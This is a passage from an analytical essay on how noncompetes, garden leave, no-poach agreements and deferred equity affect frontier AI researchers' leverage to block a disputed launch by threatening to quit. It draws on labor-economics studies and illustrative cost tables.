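| $20 million | More than 25 | 30 | Lab gives way |

Thirty people can also meet in one room and find out what the others think, without a public list of signatures. But the lab could offer each of them $15 million to stay. If they all accepted, it would spend $450 million and still be better off launching. This wouldn't work on someone like Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who wrote that he would give up his equity for a slightly better chance of survival. However, if just five of the 30 accepted, only 25 would leave, and at least 26 would have to leave for cancelling the launch to be cheaper.

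The value of the disputed decision also matters, and it has been rising quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $500 million is less than three days' revenue. Delaying a leading model for months could cost far more than $500 million. If the delay cost $5 billion, even 30 people worth $20 million each couldn't stop the launch by threatening to quit, unless their departure would also do lasting damage to the lab's ability to build the next model.

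With so few jobs to fill, managers could also take more care to choose people unlikely to object. Brookings notes that employees can influence whom a lab hires, and can resist the temptation to recruit only "true believers" who will be less critical. Employees would have to use that influence while the lab still needed enough of them that it had to listen.

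## Whether limits on moving between labs would remove the check

Automation may eventually give the labs less reason to fear departures, but a change in the law could do the same much sooner. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can move to a rival quickly because California doesn't enforce noncompetes. If the labs could stop such moves, an unhappy researcher would have to stay or give up frontier work for at least some time.

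### The law in December 2026

California has made its ban on noncompetes harder to get around. Since January 2024, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* has made void noncompetes unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed them, even if the job was in another state. An employer that signs one or tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue. A companion law, AB 1076, tells courts to read the ban broadly. It also required employers to notify current and former staff in writing about void clauses, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2023) explained.

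In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a national rule against almost all noncompetes. A Dallas tax-services firm sued, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). The FTC dropped its appeal on September 5, 2025. The agency's new head objected in the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the rule would have voided thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the FTC can't enforce the rule against anyone in the country. Each state therefore still sets its own rules on noncompetes, and researchers in San Francisco are as free to move as before.

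British courts will enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, according to CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave*. The government proposed a three-month cap in 2023, but Parliament never enacted it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) reopened the question. According to Mondaq, its options are a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, or a ban below that salary with a three-month limit above it. A ban that covered only lower earners would do nothing for AI researchers. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the government doesn't appear to have chosen an option yet.

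Google DeepMind reportedly uses these rules. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that, according to former employees who spoke to Business Insider, people working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, often face a six-month noncompete, and senior researchers a year. Some spend that time on fully paid garden leave. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively. Critics quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) thought the clauses might push researchers abroad.

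The clauses haven't stopped people leaving for rivals. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent (Fortune, 2026). Some may have worked in California, and others may have waited out their restriction.

Zeki also found that DeepMind was adding about two people in these roles for every one who left, down from roughly twelve. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta and 22 to 1 at Anthropic, both headquartered in California, which bans noncompetes. The ratio depends partly on how fast a company is growing, but such a wide gap between two companies under the same law suggests that noncompetes are only a small part of why people stay.

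### What happened when states changed their rules

Comparing workers who have signed noncompetes with workers who haven't can mislead, because employers tend to seek noncompetes from the people they least want to lose. When one state suddenly changes its law, economists can make a fairer comparison between how job moves changed there and how they changed in states that kept their old rules.

Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905, but a general reform of its antitrust law repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found more than twenty pages of legislative analysis that never gave noncompetes as a reason for the reform. A lawyer practising at the time told them that the change came "out of the blue". If employers had lobbied for it when too many staff were leaving, the study could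 have confused the cause of the change with its effect.

Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the change, either in Michigan or in other states that didn't enforce noncompetes. They counted a move when two successive patents by the same inventor belonged to different employers. Relative to inventors in the other states, those in Michigan outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers. The number of moves in Michigan still rose, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. Patents can't show whether an inventor resigned or lost their job.

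The effect was stronger for people with narrow skills. Marx and colleagues contrast a software developer, who can find work in an unrelated industry without breaking a noncompete, with a speech recognition scientist, whose offers are more likely to come from competitors. Someone who trains frontier models is in much the same position as the scientist. One lawyer said Michigan employers liked noncompetes as a "hiring shield" but came to realise they also lost a "hiring sword", since they couldn't recruit from their rivals either. A lab that is behind might not want an enforceable noncompete for the same reason.

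Hawaii, by contrast, banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses from July 1, 2015. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared technology jobs in Hawaii with those in other states and with jobs in other Hawaiian industries, so that a boom in technology or in the state wouldn't distort the result. Before the ban, about 9.1% of technology workers left a job in a typical quarter. The ban raised this by about one percentage point, or 11%.

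New hires' pay rose by 4.2%, while average pay rose by 0.7%, partly because the ban did not apply to existing contracts. The gain for new hires shrank from about 5.5% in the first year to less than 2% afterwards. Hawaii is one small state, and the figures on departures include people who were laid off. Still, the result is close to the 15.4% that Balasubramanian and colleagues cite from the published version of the Michigan study.

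Noncompetes may also affect people who never signed one, because fewer jobs open up when fewer people leave. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement reduced pay and job moves, and that these effects extended across state borders.

These averages probably understate what a noncompete does to someone who has signed one, since many of the workers in Michigan and Hawaii hadn't. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem with an experiment in which two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, with noncompetes included at random. Leaving out the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 36–52%. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that this led to leaks of secrets, which employers often give as the reason for noncompetes.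 But a freelance recruiter probably knows nothing as valuable as a new method for training a frontier model.

A noncompete can deter people from changing jobs even where no court would enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used data on 11,500 people and found that those with noncompetes moved less, and were more likely to move to companies that didn't compete with their employer, whether or not their state enforced the clause. This is only a correlation, but *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them, and that this probably leads them to pass up better jobs. California's notices should help to correct the mistake. A researcher with a multimillion-dollar offer is less likely to make this mistake, because the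 rival's lawyers will explain the law.

### Speaking up when losing a job costs more

None of these studies, or the ones that follow, measures decisions about AI safety. The closest evidence is about whether workers report wrongdoing when losing their jobs would cost them more.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, workers filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so the extra complaints weren't all trivial. The effects were strongest at firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

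North Carolina did the opposite after the Great Recession, cutting its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and shortening the period for which people could claim it. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) tested whether this silenced victims of harassment. They couldn't count unreported harassment, so they looked at the strength of the complaints people did make. If victims with weaker or less severe cases keep quiet, a larger share of the remaining complaints should have merit. The share that the federal regulator judged to have merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other states. Dahl and Knepper concluded that more victims were staying silent because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

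A noncompete could make a researcher lose more income after being dismissed by ruling out the jobs that would pay best, much as low unemployment benefits could for other workers. The comparison is imperfect, because unemployment benefits matter little to someone earning $350,000, and it is easier to agree that harassment is wrong than that a lab has cut a safety test too short. Researchers have a little more protection in Britain, where an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract generally can't enforce the noncompete afterwards.

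Two studies suggest that restrictions on moving affect how people behave while they stay. *Study finds noncompete clauses affect how employees behave, to benefit of employers* (University of Kansas School of Business, 2019) reports that mutual fund managers with noncompetes take less risk and align their behaviour with their employers' goals. *Labor Market Mobility and Expectation Management* (Wang, Tang and Zhou, 2021) examined how company managers influence investors' forecasts, and its results fit the idea that managers with fewer places to go feel more pressure to meet earnings expectations. A research manager with few other places to work might be less willing to delay a launch that investors were waiting for, although caution about risk could also lead a manager to ask for more testing.

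### Four ways to hold on to staff

An employer can make leaving harder with a noncompete, garden leave, a no-poach agreement or deferred equity (shares that vest over several years). Each affects some kinds of departure much more than others.

| | Joining a rival | Founding a new lab | Leaving the field | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Barred for a set time | Barred for a set time | Allowed | Riskier, since dismissal costs more |
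| Garden leave | Delayed, with pay | Delayed, with pay | Delayed, with pay | Limited until the leave ends |
| No-poach agreement | Fewer offers | Allowed | Allowed | Riskier, with fewer offers to fall back on |
| Deferred equity | Cheap if the rival replaces it | Expensive | Expensive | Risky until the shares vest |

A noncompete covers new companies as well as existing ones, so it could have delayed the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Evidence on start-ups in general is mixed. Marx and colleagues cite research that found proportionally more new biotechnology firms in states that didn't enforce noncompetes, but when Michigan began enforcing them, there was no detectable effect on the rate of new firms started there.

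Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage?* that some inventors responded to Michigan's change by moving away. CBS News reports that they concluded states with strict enforcement were losing their most productive and collaborative inventors. For a DeepMind researcher in London, the obvious destination is San Francisco. A California court would probably refuse to enforce the noncompete, but an English court might still order the researcher to comply, and few people would want to risk conflicting rulings.

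Garden leave is easier on the researcher, who still draws a salary. But they remain an employee, with duties of loyalty and confidentiality, so they may have to wait months before they can criticise the company. By then the launch they objected to is no longer news. Garden leave is expensive for the lab. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of about $1.2 million a year, paying 150 people not to work for a year would cost $180 million.

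Employers often make no-poach agreements in secret, so a researcher may never learn why recruiters have stopped calling. They can still apply to a rival, but without an offer they will find it harder to convince a manager that they might leave. The National Academies note that the US Justice Department has acted against technology firms in the San Francisco Bay Area over such agreements. The department sued Apple, Google and other companies in 2010. There is no public evidence of a no-poach agreement between today's frontier labs. If OpenAI and Microsoft had made one before November 2023, the OpenAI staff who signed the letter threatening to quit would have lost their best alternative.

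A noncompete mainly affects researchers who want to join a rival lab. Deferred equity mainly affects those who don't, because a rival can replace what a new hire forfeits, while someone who starts a company, leaves the field or loses their job for speaking up usually bears the loss alone. Zoë Hitzig, Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson all resigned without announcing a move to another lab, so a noncompete might have made little difference to them. California's ban on noncompetes therefore protects a researcher who leaves for a better job more fully than one who leaves in protest and stops building frontier models.

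Equity may also discourage employees who stay from speaking out. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, averaging 2.49% of all the company's shares, compared with 1.62% at similar firms. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, calls the evidence largely circumstantial. For instance, a company whose share price is too high may grant options because they are a cheap way to pay people. AI labs pay in equity mainly to compete for staff, but it could still discourage employees from criticising the company.

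### The disputed launch with a bar on moving

In the earlier example of a $500 million launch, each departure costs the lab $5 million, and 150 researchers would quit at a personal loss of $1 million each, which is more than enough to stop the launch. If their contracts barred them from working for a competitor for a year, and missing a year of a rival's pay and equity cost each of them another $4 million, their personal loss would rise to $5 million. Only 40 would still be willing to leave, and the launch would go ahead.

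A shorter bar might not defeat the threat. The table assumes that willingness to leave falls steadily as the personal loss rises from $1 million to $5 million:

| Length of the bar | Personal loss | Willing to leave | Cost to the lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 150 | $750 million | Lab gives way |
| 3 months | $2 million | 122 | $610 million | Lab gives way |
| 6 months | $3 million | 95 | $475 million | Launch goes ahead |
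| 12 months | $5 million | 40 | $200 million | Launch goes ahead |

With these numbers, the threat to quit would still work under the three-month cap on non-competes that Britain considered in 2023, but not under the six-month and one-year terms reported at DeepMind.

The fall from 150 to 40 is far larger than any effect in the studies, though. A drop of 19.8%, as in Michigan, would leave 120 people, enough to stop the launch. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues implies that adding a noncompete reduces moves by about 26–34%, which would leave between 99 and 110 people, so the lab's decision could go either way. But these are averages for people changing jobs one at a time, often for modest pay rises. If 150 researchers tried to join one competitor together, the lab would have a strong reason to sue them.

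A bar on moving between labs also makes each departure less costly for the lab, because a rival has to wait to learn what the researcher knows. If a three-month wait reduced the cost of each departure from $5 million to $4 million, losing 122 people would cost $488 million, and the lab would launch after all.

The rival could get around the noncompete by paying researchers while they wait for it to expire. Paying all 150 of them $4 million each would cost $600 million. A large company could afford that, since it is a small fraction of what Microsoft thought it might cost to hire Sam Altman and his team in 2023. But a rival would have more reason to pay for five people who understand a valuable training method than for a hundred who might object to its launches next year. A noncompete could therefore leave the most sought-after researchers with much of their influence while taking it from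 their colleagues.

### If researchers couldn't leave for a rival

If Hirschman and Gehlbach are right that people with poor alternatives have more reason to organise, limits on moving might lead to more petitions and union campaigns, like the one at DeepMind in London. But in Gehlbach's model, organising doesn't fully make up for the loss of a good exit option, so researchers who protested more would not necessarily have more influence.

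The whistleblowing studies also count against this argument, since they found that people spoke up less when losing a job would hurt them more. But they mostly concern individuals, whom an employer can single out, and people are safer acting in a large group. Freeman's research on unions fits Hirschman's view better. It shows that people with a voice at work quit less, but it doesn't show whether people speak up more when they can't quit. To settle this, we would need to compare organising at many similar labs with and without limits on moving, and there are only a handful of frontier labs.

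Researchers could still leave the field. Technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and those who switched earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). This kind of exit has a safety advantage, because the researcher's skills don't go to another company in the race. Some might join a regulator or an outside evaluator such as METR, if their contracts didn't treat it as a competitor. But a one-year bar would have prevented Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he made within about two weeks. In the example, only 40 people would leave on these terms, and they couldn't stop the launch.

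The employees' letter of November 2023 is a reason to want researchers to have less power, since it helped defeat a board that had a duty to put the mission first. If their contracts had barred them from joining another lab for a year, the employees could not have counted on starting at Microsoft within days, and the directors would have had more time to explain themselves. The board might still have lost, since investors were already pressing it and senior managers could have quit anyway.

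A noncompete also applies whether researchers are threatening a careful board or careless managers. The company holds the right to enforce it, and managers speak for the company in most disputes, so they could use it against safety researchers who wanted a longer test. Curi's reporting that researchers helped move OpenAI towards accepting regulation suggests that staff influence sometimes favours more oversight. One dramatic case in which staff influence went the other way isn't enough to show that oversight would improve without that influence.

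Some people might support restrictions to slow AI development. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement led to fewer patents and less innovation, even though companies invested more in research. At the labs, stricter enforcement could slow the spread of both new training methods and safety methods, and the extra investment might matter more because AI progress depends heavily on computing power. Limiting training runs would slow development more directly, without reducing staff's influence over their employers.

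Whistleblower laws could replace some of the leverage researchers would lose if they couldn't move freely between labs. Dahl and Knepper cite research that found 12% fewer serious injuries in states that adopted whistleblower protections in the 1970s and 1980s. This evidence is unusually good because it measures harm to workers rather than the number of complaints. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that people filed more lawsuits after American court decisions increased the financial incentive to report fraud against the government. A large enough reward could make up for lost equity. But researchers can threaten to quit over any launch, while under a law like California's SB 53 they may have nothing to report if the launch is legal.

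A noncompete wouldn't weaken a strike, since strikers don't need another employer to hire them. A union would therefore be a better substitute for the threat to quit than a petition would. But British law limits what unions can strike over, and most frontier researchers don't belong to a union.

Contracts could also exempt people who leave for reasons of conscience. A noncompete might lapse, for example, when a researcher resigns after the lab rejects their written safety objection. But anyone with a better-paid offer could file a written objection before resigning. Somebody independent would have to decide which objections were sincere, probably while the researcher's new employer was waiting for an answer. The right to refuse a project, which DeepMind's union members want, avoids this problem because the researcher stays at the lab. However, the lab can usually give the work to someone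 else.

An exemption that depended on the researcher's destination would be easier to run. A lab could let people leave immediately for a university, a regulator or a safety evaluator, and let their equity keep vesting while they worked there. Few people would use this to get higher pay. No frontier lab is known to offer such terms, so there is no evidence of how many researchers would take them. The lab would also have less reason to fear these departures than moves to a rival, because they would not strengthen a competitor.
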